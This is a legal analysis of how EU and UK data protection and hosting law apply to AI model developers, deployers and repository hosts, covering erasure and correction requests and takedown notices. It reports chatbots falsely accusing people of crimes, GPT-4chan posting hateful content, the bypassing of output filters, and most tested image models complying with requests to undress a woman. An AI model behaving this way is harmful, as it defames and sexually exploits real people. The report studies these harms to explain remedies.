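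CNIL has a more practical standard for companies that reuse a *dataset*. It asks them to check that the dataset's description names its source, that the dataset does not obviously come from a crime or fall under an official ban, and that there is no glaring doubt about its lawfulness. It also asks them to check whether the dataset includes sensitive data. CNIL considers these checks generally sufficient. A company that downloads a model could reasonably start with the same checks, but CNIL wrote them for datasets, so they are not guaranteed to be enough for a model.

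**The developer anonymises the model first.** If the model then runs without processing personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not affect later users. The law still covers any personal data that users type in, and an authority can still punish the developer for the unlawful training. Developers therefore have a strong reason to call their models anonymous, but the EDPB stresses that the claim alone is not enough. Nor would it be enough to unlearn one person's data, since the model must be anonymous for everyone in the training data.

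The authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. It can order erasure even if nobody has requested it. Any order must be proportionate, given the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. The authority may also consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

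The cost of retraining a large model would therefore matter, but it would not decide the case by itself. An order to A would not affect downloaded copies, so the authority would also have to deal with the companies that control those copies, wherever they are.

### Shared control over closed models

The ICO thinks that the developer of a closed model often shares control with the companies that deploy it. The developer chooses the training data, the model's design, the safeguards and the form of access. These choices largely determine what happens when a customer uses the model, and the customer may be unable to examine or change them. The ICO kept this position in its response to the consultation, saying that such developers are unlikely to be only processors when others deploy their models.

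It received 16 responses. Five of the seven respondents who used its survey form agreed with its analysis, but technology companies and trade bodies largely did not. They accepted that developers are controllers when they train models, but argued that developers have too little influence over deployment to be controllers there too, because customers usually choose entirely separate purposes. One industry body said that the stronger party could push its duties onto the weaker one and that joint control could delay replies to people who ask for their data. One technology company preferred contracts with clear roles and liabilities.

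The ICO replied that joint controllers do not have to share every duty equally. They agree on who does what, but no other contract between them can override the facts about who has control. This reply addresses the complaint about equal responsibility better than the one about bargaining power. A small application builder can hardly negotiate terms with a large developer, and because the ICO decides case by case, neither can know its exact legal position in advance.

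The ICO's position has a clear advantage for removal, though, because only the developer of a closed model can change its weights. If the developer were a processor, it could say it was waiting for instructions from a customer that knew nothing about the training data.

Some respondents also argued that a developer remains a processor when it uses customers' data to improve its own models, because the customers benefit from the improvements. The ICO rejected this argument because a developer that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, even if others benefit too.

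### Roles in four common arrangements

The table shows how the test applies to four arrangements, assuming that each stage involves personal data. In all four, the developer is the controller for training the base model.

| Arrangement | Who controls the processing when people use the application | Who controls the added data |
|---|---|---|
| Closed API | Application builder, with the developer as processor or joint controller | Application builder, possibly jointly with the developer if it does the fine-tuning |
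| Cloud resale | Application builder, usually with the cloud company as processor; possibly the developer too | Application builder, usually with the cloud company as processor |
| Downloaded and fine-tuned weights | Whoever decides to use the model for its own purposes | Fine-tuner |
| Retrieval store added by the application builder | Application builder, with other roles depending on how it gets the model | Application builder |

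When a developer offers its model through a *closed API*, the ICO treats the developer as a processor if the application builder has meaningful influence over the fine-tuning and the later use, and as a joint controller if the builder does not. A developer that acts as a processor can't use the builder's data to train its base model unless the builder agrees to pass the data on and the developer becomes a separate controller.

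The ICO's examples do not cover *cloud resale*. When AWS runs a developer's model, the developer has no access to customers' prompts, and AWS would normally be the application builder's processor. Anthropic, which runs Claude itself for Microsoft's customers, is closer to a developer that offers its own API. But lack of access does not rule out joint control. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, although the operator received only anonymous statistics. A customer could use the same reasoning against a developer whose choices shape every answer the model gives, but that would stretch the ruling considerably.

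Companies that download weights and run them on their own machines are likely to be separate controllers, according to the ICO. The developer remains responsible for the original training and, if the weights contain personal data, for the decision to publish them. The ICO warns that publication is irreversible and tells developers to erase or anonymise the data first. If they cannot, it recommends more controlled access, such as an API.

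The controller is easiest to identify for a *retrieval store*. The application builder chooses the documents and the reason for searching them, so it is the store's controller regardless of who developed the model. A company that only hosts the store on the builder's instructions is a processor.

In the fictional chain, E is the controller for what its chatbot tells people about the woman. This is true even under the Hamburg view, because an output that names her and accuses her of fraud is personal data. E therefore cannot turn her away by saying that it did not train the model. D is probably E's processor, unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. C is the controller for its fine-tuning data, and A is the controller for the sports club's page in its training data.

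It is less clear whether A and C also have duties concerning the weights. The EDPB's position covers inaccurate data that a model infers about people in its training data, which included the woman's name. A could reply that the name in the accusation came from the prompt and that its model also produces accusations about invented people, so the model holds nothing about her in particular. No rule clearly settles that argument.

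### Changes still under discussion

Three pieces of work could make these roles clearer. One is a set of recommendations from CNIL on the duties of each party in the AI chain, including for non-anonymous and open-source models. CNIL (2025) promised them by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 its guidance still listed the sheet on non-anonymous models as forthcoming.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026, accept that the same data may be anonymous for one entity but not for another. Once final, they will replace the 2014 guidance that the EDPB told authorities to use when assessing AI models. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

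In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would no longer be personal data for a controller that lacks reasonable means to identify the person, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that this would narrow the concept of personal data too far.

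The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it kept the current definition and added wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised an earlier Council text for giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform.

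Negotiations on the final law cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its position. *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (noyb, 2026) analysed more than 1,000 of its members' proposed amendments. The present definition still applies. If the Commission's version became law, a repository host that never runs the models it stores could argue more easily that the weights are not personal data when it holds them. E would gain much less, because its users give the chatbot people's names and the chatbot answers with claims about those people.

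## Answering a request to erase or correct personal data

The woman the chatbot calls a criminal can use three rights against any company that controls her data. Article 16 of the GDPR lets her have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain cases, for example if the company no longer needs them, or if she objects to their use and the company has no overriding reason to continue. Article 15 lets her find out what data the company holds about her, where it got them and who has received them.

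She should request correction, erasure and access. A correction request best suits a false accusation, but only an erasure request can oblige the developer of a public model to alert companies it has never dealt with. An access request can show her who else to write to. According to CNIL, a company that did not design its model should tell people who request access where the model came from. Application builder E should therefore direct her to fine-tuner C and developer A.

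### The time limit

Under the GDPR (EUR-Lex, 2016), a controller has one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. It can take up to two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must tell the person within the first month and explain why. A controller that refuses a request must give its reasons within one month and tell the person that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

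The one-month limit applies only to the reply. Articles 16 and 17 require the controller to correct or erase the data "without undue delay", which may mean in less than a month.

A controller may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. In the UK, the one-month response period starts when the proof arrives, according to *Rights of the data subject*, the UK version of the same chapter. The UK period also pauses while a person clarifies which information they want, but only for access requests, so a developer gets no pause when it asks a person seeking erasure to provide sample prompts.

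### Training data or model

CNIL recommends that controllers tell people whether they have interpreted a request as being about the training data or the model. Otherwise, someone told "we have erased your data" could think it was removed from the model when it was only removed from the training data.

Requests about training data resemble requests about any other large dataset. The developer searches for the person, then corrects a wrong label or deletes a document. If the developer collected its text from a huge number of web pages, CNIL suggests that it ask the person for the addresses of pages that mention them and check these against an index, but the law does not require developers to record every address. People also may not know what to ask for. Some respondents told CNIL (2025) in a consultation that people generally receive no notice that a developer is using their data.

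To check the model, the developer tries the person's prompts and some of its own. If it no longer has the training data, it can still choose what to test for based on the kinds of data it used. For instance, a developer that trained on court reports would look for accusations and convictions.

If the tests show that the model has memorised something about the person, CNIL expects the developer to confirm this and, if the person asked for a copy of their data, to supply examples of the outputs. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may still have memorised their data. The developer of a large language model could rarely justify telling someone outright that it holds nothing about them.

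### When the controller cannot identify the person

Article 11 frees controllers from keeping or collecting extra information just to identify people who make requests. A controller that can show that it cannot identify someone does not have to grant them access, correction or erasure. For example, a developer that has blurred the faces in photographs, to hold no more data than it needs, does not have to keep the originals in case somebody in them makes a request.

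The exemption ends if the person supplies information that makes identification possible, such as a photograph, a username or a web address. The controller may use this information only to handle the request.

CNIL accepts that developers can rely on Article 11 for models too, unless the model obviously contains the person's data. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become a "dangerous loophole", because almost any developer could say it cannot find one person among billions of weights. They quote CNIL's statement that it does not seem possible today for a controller to identify a particular person.

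CNIL's full sentence is narrower than the quotation. It concerns identifying *all* the data a model has memorised about someone who has supplied no further information. A woman who sends the developer a false answer and the prompt that produced it has supplied further information, so the developer has little excuse for saying it cannot find her data.

The loophole still affects people who suspect that a model holds their data but have never seen it in an answer. Making developers search harder for that data would be risky because, as Graßhoff and colleagues point out, any attack on a model to find one person's data may expose other people's. CNIL stresses that its position depends on the current state of the technology, so developers could lose this loophole as testing methods improve.

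An application builder can hardly use the exemption for its retrieval store, which consists of documents that it can search by name.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

When a developer finds that its model produces someone's data, CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the burden on the controller in deciding whether to require a remedy.

The harm depends on how sensitive the data are and what could happen if the model disclosed them. CNIL also considers fabricated output, such as a false statement that someone has committed a crime or died. The burden depends on whether a remedy is practical, how much computing, staff and money it would require, and how much it would damage the environment.

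In the first of two examples from CNIL, a large language model trained on public sources gives users correct information about the positions certain public figures hold. One of these people asks the developer to erase their data from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.

The second example is a model that helps insurance companies. Its developer trained it on real cases and did not make it anonymous, because that would have harmed its performance. A person who had not objected to being in the training data finds that certain questions make the model reveal the financial settlement of their claim. The controller must in principle offer a solution.

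These examples leave out the hardest case, in which a very large model harms a private person. The accusation against the woman is at least as damaging as the insurance leak, but retraining A's model would be as expensive as in the first example. The most sensible reading is that A may refuse to retrain because of the cost but must still try something cheaper.

CNIL applies the same test to requests for correction. A court might be stricter, because Article 16 does not mention cost.

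### Retraining and filters

CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy because it erases or corrects the data in the model itself. The developer changes the dataset first and then retrains. It may handle requests together in a periodic retraining run, and CNIL accepts that the scale of the work can justify the two-month extension. If the next run falls after the extended deadline, the developer can use a filter until then.

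A developer can retrain in this way only if it still has the training data. According to CNIL, a developer that cannot identify the people in its dataset does not have to keep the data just to make retraining possible. Each periodic run also has to start from scratch, which the run that produced Apertus 1.5 did not do.

If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, provided the controller can show that the filter works and nobody can get around it. Few filters would meet this standard if an authority applied it literally. Graßhoff and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed such filters, and doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure.

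CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have complained. For products that do not need to name anyone, a general rule might use software that recognises names in the output and replaces them with codes. Such a rule would protect people who have never complained, including those who do not know that the model mentions them.

A list of blocked names protects only the people on it, and it can reveal who they are. Anybody could find out that ChatGPT was blocking the name "David Mayer" by asking about him. CNIL warns that, more subtly, a filter can change the pattern of a model's answers enough for an attacker to work out who has objected.

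However, general rules do not suit every product. A public chatbot that replaced every name with a code could not tell a pupil that George Orwell wrote *1984*. Its builder would need either a well-protected list or a narrower rule, such as one that covers only criminal accusations.

### Whether a person can insist on full retraining

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) take a stricter view than CNIL in *Algorithms that forget*. They argue, in a passage that Graßhoff and colleagues quote, that full retraining is the only current method with a theoretically proven guarantee of removal. They conclude that a person who asks for retraining has a legal basis in Article 17, and that the controller should retrain the model to comply fully with the GDPR.

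Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends the opposite practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Kota says that privacy teams delete the person's source data and exclude the person from future training, but do not retrain existing models. Kota considers this enough if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model neither memorises nor leaks data. If any of these conditions fails, the company should again consider a planned update of the model. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested this position in enforcement.

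The stricter argument is strongest when a model has memorised real data and is cheap to retrain. A developer that could retrain a small model for about $31,000 would struggle to explain why it left someone's medical history in the weights. The argument is weaker for a model that costs millions to retrain, because it would require showing that the GDPR demands a proven guarantee at any cost.

Neither approach helps the woman much, because the accusation against her was made up. Further training could help her, even though it doesn't erase anything in the sense Juliussen and colleagues mean.

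Unlearning could offer a middle way for memorised data. A developer can also use it to correct data, by removing the wrong information and then training the model on the right information. But Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify the result, and they say it is unclear how far a developer may refuse a request on the grounds that unlearning would damage its model.

### What the developer must pass on

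The developer may not control the product in which a filter has to run, so CNIL says the provider of a model should give deployers the means to apply filters and meet their own obligations. For an open-weight model, that could mean publishing a tested filter with the weights. A developer that retrains a model also has to supply the updated version to its users, if necessary under a contract that allows them to use only a regularly updated version.

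CNIL planned to clarify in 2026 how the GDPR applies to non-anonymous models, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. The publications from late May to early December 2026 listed in CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* do not include its promised guidance on dividing these duties.

The inference host has a firmer duty if it is a processor. Under Article 28, its contract with the controller must require it to help answer requests, as far as possible. E can therefore ask D to filter answers or look up which model version produced the accusation. E has no such contract with A, but it may be able to find A. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* calls it good practice for companies that reuse a model to pass on the original controller's contact details.

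The controller's duty to tell others depends on how it supplies the model, as Graßhoff and colleagues explain.

| How the controller supplies the model | After erasure | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Only as a service on its own machines | It updates its own copy | It updates its own copy |
| To selected recipients | It tells each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) | The same |
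| To the public | It takes reasonable steps to tell other controllers, given the technology and the cost (Article 17(2)) | Article 17(2) does not apply |

To make Article 19 workable, CNIL recommends supplying data through an API where possible, or at least logging who downloads them. Reaching everyone who has downloaded a popular open-weight model would be almost impossible. Graßhoff and colleagues note that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. A notice on the download page and a message to registered users would be reasonable steps.

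### The complaint about ChatGPT's murder story

A disputed request can move slowly. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply that did not address his case. On 20 March 2025, noyb took the matter to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority.

noyb relied on Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Besides asking for deletion and fine-tuning, it asked Datatilsynet to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data during the investigation and suggested a fine. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still reviewing the case and was researching ways to reduce hallucinations.

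Deleting the false answer is much easier than fine-tuning the model. The answer remained in a stored conversation, which OpenAI could delete like any other record. Fine-tuning would have to change how the model answers questions about Holmen, and noyb did not propose a way to check whether it had worked.

noyb also tried to keep the case in Norway. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", one lead authority handles cross-border cases against a company, normally in the country of its main EU office. OpenAI has an office in Dublin, but noyb filed the complaint only against the American company. It argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the model, since noyb could find only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer roles.

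The Irish Data Protection Commission had nevertheless become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. The complaint was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after it began, according to noyb (2025). noyb's earlier complaint against OpenAI, about a wrong date of birth, was also still pending after two years and five months, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither case has established whether an authority would order a developer to fine-tune its model for one person.

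### The fictional complaint, date by date

The woman writes to E on 1 June 2026. She encloses her question and the chatbot's answer, and asks for correction, erasure and access. E has until 1 July to reply.

E runs its tests on 2 June and finds that neither its retrieval store nor its instructions caused the accusation. The next day it adds a filter that blocks any claim that a named person has committed a crime unless a document or search result supports it. E then asks her question 300 times, and the accusation never appears. If the chatbot still made it in 1% of answers, the chance of 300 answers without it would be about 5% (0.99^300).

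E replies on 12 June that its store contains nothing about her, that the accusation comes from the model, and that the filter now blocks it. E adds that it cannot correct the base model, gives her contact details for C and A, and explains how to complain to the authority.

She writes to A on 15 June, so A has until 15 July to respond. A asks for her prompts and the addresses of any web pages about her. She sends the prompts but knows of no pages. A searches its training data for her name, finds the sports club's page and deletes it from the data at her request. It warns her that the deletion does not change the current model.

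A could now refuse to do more by arguing that it cannot identify her in the weights. That would be hard to defend, because she has sent prompts that produce the accusation in more than a quarter of answers. A could also argue that the model holds nothing about her and only generates fictitious crimes. That argument is legally stronger, but refusing on that basis would leave the accusation in every unfiltered product.

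Instead, A writes on 10 July that it needs until 15 September to train the model to answer "I don't know" about private people, and it refuses to retrain the model from scratch. This refusal would probably be acceptable under CNIL's test, because A is offering a cheaper remedy that is more likely to work. If A had ignored her, she could have complained to the authority after 15 July, but she might have waited as long as Holmen.

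A publishes the new weights on 8 September and sends her its test results. It also notifies C and asks repository host B to put a notice on the old version's download page. E has to keep its filter running until C has rebuilt its derived model on the new weights and D has started running it.

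## Sending a takedown notice to a host

Repository host B still has the old version of developer A's model on its site. Someone who wants those files removed can send B a *takedown notice*, which asks a host to remove or disable access to specified material, and B can take them down in minutes. The sender does not have to show that the host is a controller or that the material concerns a person. The notice can be about a pirated novel, an intimate picture or a model, as long as the material is illegal.

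### The bargain behind hosting immunity

Under both EU law and US copyright law, a repository host is not liable for a user's material until it knows that the material is illegal, and it keeps this immunity only if it then acts promptly. This is a compromise, because a host that was never liable would have little reason to remove anything, but if it were liable from the moment of upload, it would have to inspect every file first or stop taking uploads.

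Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the main EU law on online intermediaries, a host loses its immunity if it has actual knowledge of illegal content and does not promptly remove it or disable access to it. In a claim for damages, it is enough that the host knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. To hold a host without immunity liable, the claimant must still show that it broke some other law. Courts can order even an immune host to remove material.

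Article 8 forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. Under Article 7, a host that searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its immunity just for searching. But whatever it finds counts as knowledge, so a host that would rather not remove content has a reason not to search for it.

The host's knowledge must concern a particular item. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of sites that host AI models, explains that a notice must be precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognise the illegality without having to carry out a detailed legal or factual examination. Article 16 of the DSA contains a similar test.

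The UK kept a version of the EU's hosting rule after leaving. In the US, section 512 of the copyright law gives hosts conditional immunity for copyright infringement. For most other claims, including defamation, section 230 of the Communications Act protects hosts even after they receive a notice, which Gorwa and Veale call a global anomaly. Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal law, including its ban on sexual images of children.

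The rule for intimate images is now stricter. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty covers AI-made images as well as real ones, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) reports that the UK now has a 48-hour limit too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, warned companies on 9 September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

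### What a valid notice contains

| | EU, any illegal content (DSA Article 16) | US, copyright (section 512) | US, intimate images (Take It Down Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Anyone, with a name and email address (not needed for child sexual abuse material) | The rights holder or an agent, with a signature and contact details | The person shown or their representative, with a signature and contact details |
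| Location | The exact web address, and more detail if the host needs it | The work, and enough information to find the infringing material | Enough information to find the image |
| Reasons | Why the material is illegal | A good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use | A good-faith belief that the person did not consent, with relevant information |
| Declaration | That the sender believes the notice is accurate and complete | That the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner | No separate declaration |
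| Time to act | No fixed limit, but the host must decide in a timely way | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |

A copyright takedown notice should go to the agent the host has registered with the US Copyright Office. A notice that leaves out essential details generally does not count as giving the host knowledge of infringement.

Under the DSA, the host must confirm that it has received an electronic notice, tell the sender what it decides and explain how to challenge the decision. It must also give the uploader reasons if it removes something. In the US, the uploader can answer a copyright notice with a counter-notice. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender goes to court. Gorwa and Veale point out that a counter-notice requires uploaders to identify themselves, so anonymous programmers may prefer to lose the file.

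### A model as stored material and as a tool

Lawmakers designed takedown procedures for items that a host can open and check, such as a photograph or a song. A model also has a web address, but a host that opens the file sees only billions of numbers. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to moderate because they hold content and are also tools for making new content.

Gorwa and Veale see little difference between hosting a text and hosting a model that has memorised it, if anyone can easily extract the text. They compare such a model to a compressed file that everyone knows how to open. A host that ignored a valid notice about the model could therefore be liable for the text inside it. For a novel, this depends on whether the model's weights count as a copy of the work, and courts have disagreed about that. The comparison works less well when a model combines scattered facts into something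 that appeared in no single document, because the host may be unable to foresee the result.

Some criminal laws treat a tool the same way as the illegal material it produces. Gorwa and Veale give the example of UK law on sexual images of children, which covers computer-generated "pseudo-photographs" and data that can be converted into one. They think some image models would count as such data.

For other tools, a host can look at what the uploader intended, what people have done with the model or what they could do with it. Intention is the easiest to judge, because uploaders often state it in text that a host can read without running the model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the metadata of thousands of downloadable model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for image models. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, also titled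 *Deepfakes on Demand*, 96% of the models for imitating real people targeted women, and many had names, descriptions and tags showing that they were meant for intimate imagery.

A host that judged models by what people could do with them would have to remove far too many, since many general image models can produce a nude. To judge a model by its actual misuse, the host needs evidence from outside its own site, which the person sending the notice has to supply.

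Hosts have already had trouble with notices about ordinary software tools. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. The association argued that the program bypassed YouTube's copy protection, which US copyright law forbids separately from copying. GitHub took the program down, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice that it did not bypass the protection. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to defend programmers against similar notices. To answer the legal question, GitHub had to understand how the program worked, and a model is harder to inspect than a program.

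Gorwa and Veale suggest that hosts publish templates for "evidence packs" to show people what to send when they report a model. For a false accusation or a memorised text, a pack could include the kind of test records that application builder E kept. Nobody should try to reproduce sexual images of children, and a report to the police or a hotline needs only the page's address and description.

Gorwa and Veale doubt that evidence that takes scientific analysis to verify would give a host the knowledge EU law requires, but proving that a model's weights contain harmful knowledge often takes that kind of evidence. A test that the host can repeat in a minute with one plain prompt is more likely to meet the requirement than a long statistical report.

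### Three notices to repository host B

Suppose a teacher finds an adapter on B's site that carries her name and makes an image model produce nude pictures of her. The adapter's page shows four samples. If the US law applies to B, B has 48 hours to remove them after she sends a valid request. The adapter can produce thousands more, but the 48-hour duty probably does not cover it because it is not itself a picture.

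A DSA notice can cover the adapter too, but she has to explain which law it breaks. Euronews' *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026) reports that an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, which may help her do so. The adapter's name and samples make its purpose so plain that B could hardly claim to need a detailed examination.

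In the US she may have to rely on B's own rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that Hugging Face was storing many such files targeting celebrities, contrary to its content policy. At the time, neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing these tools.

The woman described as a criminal in answers from A's language model would have a much weaker case. To check her notice, B would have to run the model dozens of times and then apply some country's defamation law to the answers. If B complied, it would remove a general-purpose model that thousands of people use lawfully. B would probably refuse, and a court might well support the refusal. Her requests to E and A are more likely to help.

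A novelist who finds that the model reproduces text from her book can quite easily identify the work, the repository and the prompts that produce the text. But section 512 covers infringing *material*, and B, the host, can reply that the weights are not a copy of her book.

### GPT-4chan

The best-documented early decision by a repository host involved no takedown notice. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber in Switzerland, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the same board. According to Gorwa and Veale, it posted more than 30,000 times before he switched it off.

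Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in the site's browser "playground". A graduate student tried the playground four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. The model answered one with a racial slur and responded to a sentence about climate change with an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several prominent researchers called the experiment unethical.

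Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. He offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and the site disabled the playground and one-click deployment. These changes would have made the model harder for casual visitors to use while still letting researchers study it, for example to build detectors for hate speech.

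The staff then looked for a licence or access control that would limit the model to research. They wrote that they could not find one, and blocked access completely. The model's page and discussion stayed online. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and that the site should not police how people use it.

A notice under today's DSA might not have produced the same result. Several EU countries ban some hate speech, but the weights contain no post that a host could read and judge illegal. The strongest evidence was the uploader's account of how he had made and used the model. Hugging Face could act without deciding whether the model was illegal, because a private company may remove lawful material under its own rules. In 2023 it published a fuller content policy, under which it considers a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

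Private rules can also lead a host to remove too much. In August 2023 Hugging Face received a request about a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. Hugging Face removed the model because the licence of an underlying component prohibited political use. The published request is partly blacked out, so Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether a rights holder, a government or someone else sent it. They note that the model could have produced satire that many countries protect.

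### Storing, running and ranking

Delangue's first proposal treated the download and the playground differently, and the law may too. A site like Hugging Face does at least three things with a model, and hosting immunity fits some of them better than others.

*Storing weights* is closest to the kind of hosting lawmakers had in mind. The host keeps a file at the uploader's request, and a notice can identify the file by its address. If the file is illegal, the host must remove it or lose its immunity.

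*Running an application* is different because the host's machines produce new content. Hugging Face offers Spaces, small web applications that users write and the company runs, so it acts as an inference host as well as a repository host. If a visitor uses a Space to digitally undress a woman in a photograph, the host's machine creates the illegal picture. She cannot send a notice about a picture that only the visitor has seen. She can report the Space, but only if she learns which one the visitor used.

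Article 6 may also not cover that picture, because the article protects the storage of information that a user has provided. The host can argue that the Space's author wrote the code, the visitor supplied the photograph and the request, and the host only provided the computer that ran the code. A claimant can answer that nobody uploaded the picture and that the host's own equipment generated it. The claimant's argument is stronger if the host chooses the model or charges for each image.

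A host can lose its immunity if it is too active in *ranking and recommending* content. In a 2011 case about eBay, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace could not use the exemption for offers it had helped present or promote, if doing so gave it knowledge of or control over them. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that automatic indexing, search and personalised recommendations were not enough to show such knowledge. A US appeals court took a similar view of YouTube's related videos. A host is therefore probably safe sorting Spaces by popularity, but it would risk its immunity by hand-picking an undressing tool for the front page.

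A host can respond to a doubtful notice by stopping some of its services for a model and continuing others. It might switch off a Space, leave the model out of search results or require users to log in before downloading it. Gorwa and Veale found hosts using several such measures, none of which controls what people do with a downloaded copy. These measures suit models with many legitimate uses. If the stored file itself is illegal, making it harder to find does not satisfy Article 6.

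### What the Russmedia judgment changes

Immunity also has a gap for personal data, and a Romanian case has made that gap much more important. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) concerns Russmedia Digital, which runs an online marketplace. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advert there that falsely said a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

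The first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court found for the marketplace, ruling that it was only a host. A higher court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. On 2 December 2025, the Court held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advert, even though a user had written it.

A marketplace in this position must identify adverts that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before it publishes them. It must check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse the advert unless another exception applies. It must also take security measures to stop other sites from copying such adverts. It cannot use hosting immunity to avoid these duties. Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) confirms that the same reasoning applies to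 Article 6 of the DSA, which replaced the older rule in the case.

Russmedia argued that its role was purely technical, but it reserved the right to use the content, as eucrim's *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces* notes. Orrick's *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025) lists other factors that pointed to control, such as deciding who sees an advert, how the site displays and categorises it and how long it stays up. A site that categorises and ranks models makes similar decisions. Ranking may therefore help to make a host a controller under the GDPR even if it leaves the host's immunity under the DSA intact.

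The judgment could apply to the teacher's adapter, because the page's use of her name and false sexual pictures closely resembles the Romanian advert. If B is a controller, it should have checked for consent before publishing the page, and removing everything within an hour of her notice would not necessarily protect it from a claim. B could meet much of the duty to check by scanning new pages for real people's names next to sexual tags and asking those uploaders for proof of consent.

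The judgment is much harder to apply to the weights of a general model. B cannot search 70 billion weights for sensitive data before publication, or ask everyone in the training data for consent. The duty to prevent copying also makes little sense for a site that exists for downloading files. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment* urges caution about the ruling in general, because the case involved a severe breach of privacy and a specific kind of service. A sensible court would probably apply the judgment to pages and adapters about named people long before applying it to base models.

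### The audit of Hugging Face

In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of applications that Hugging Face runs without having checked them. Hugging Face then held more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million of these applications, called Spaces. Its policy prohibited sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and any sexual content involving minors. The study tested in three ways how well Spaces followed that policy.

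They first looked for safeguards in the code. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to search the source code of those that produced images or video for any step that checked user inputs or the outputs. Only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked the prompts or images that users submitted. Most of those that did check used a ready-made tool for detecting explicit pictures, which was also available to the others.

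A code review can miss a safeguard inside the model, so in the second test the researchers directly tested nine models behind image-editing Spaces. They gave each one the same AI-generated picture of a woman and a six-word request to undress her, without trying to trick the models. Seven complied. The sample is small, but it came from the Spaces that the site ranked highest. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

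The third test measured demand. The researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual, and recorded what visitors asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

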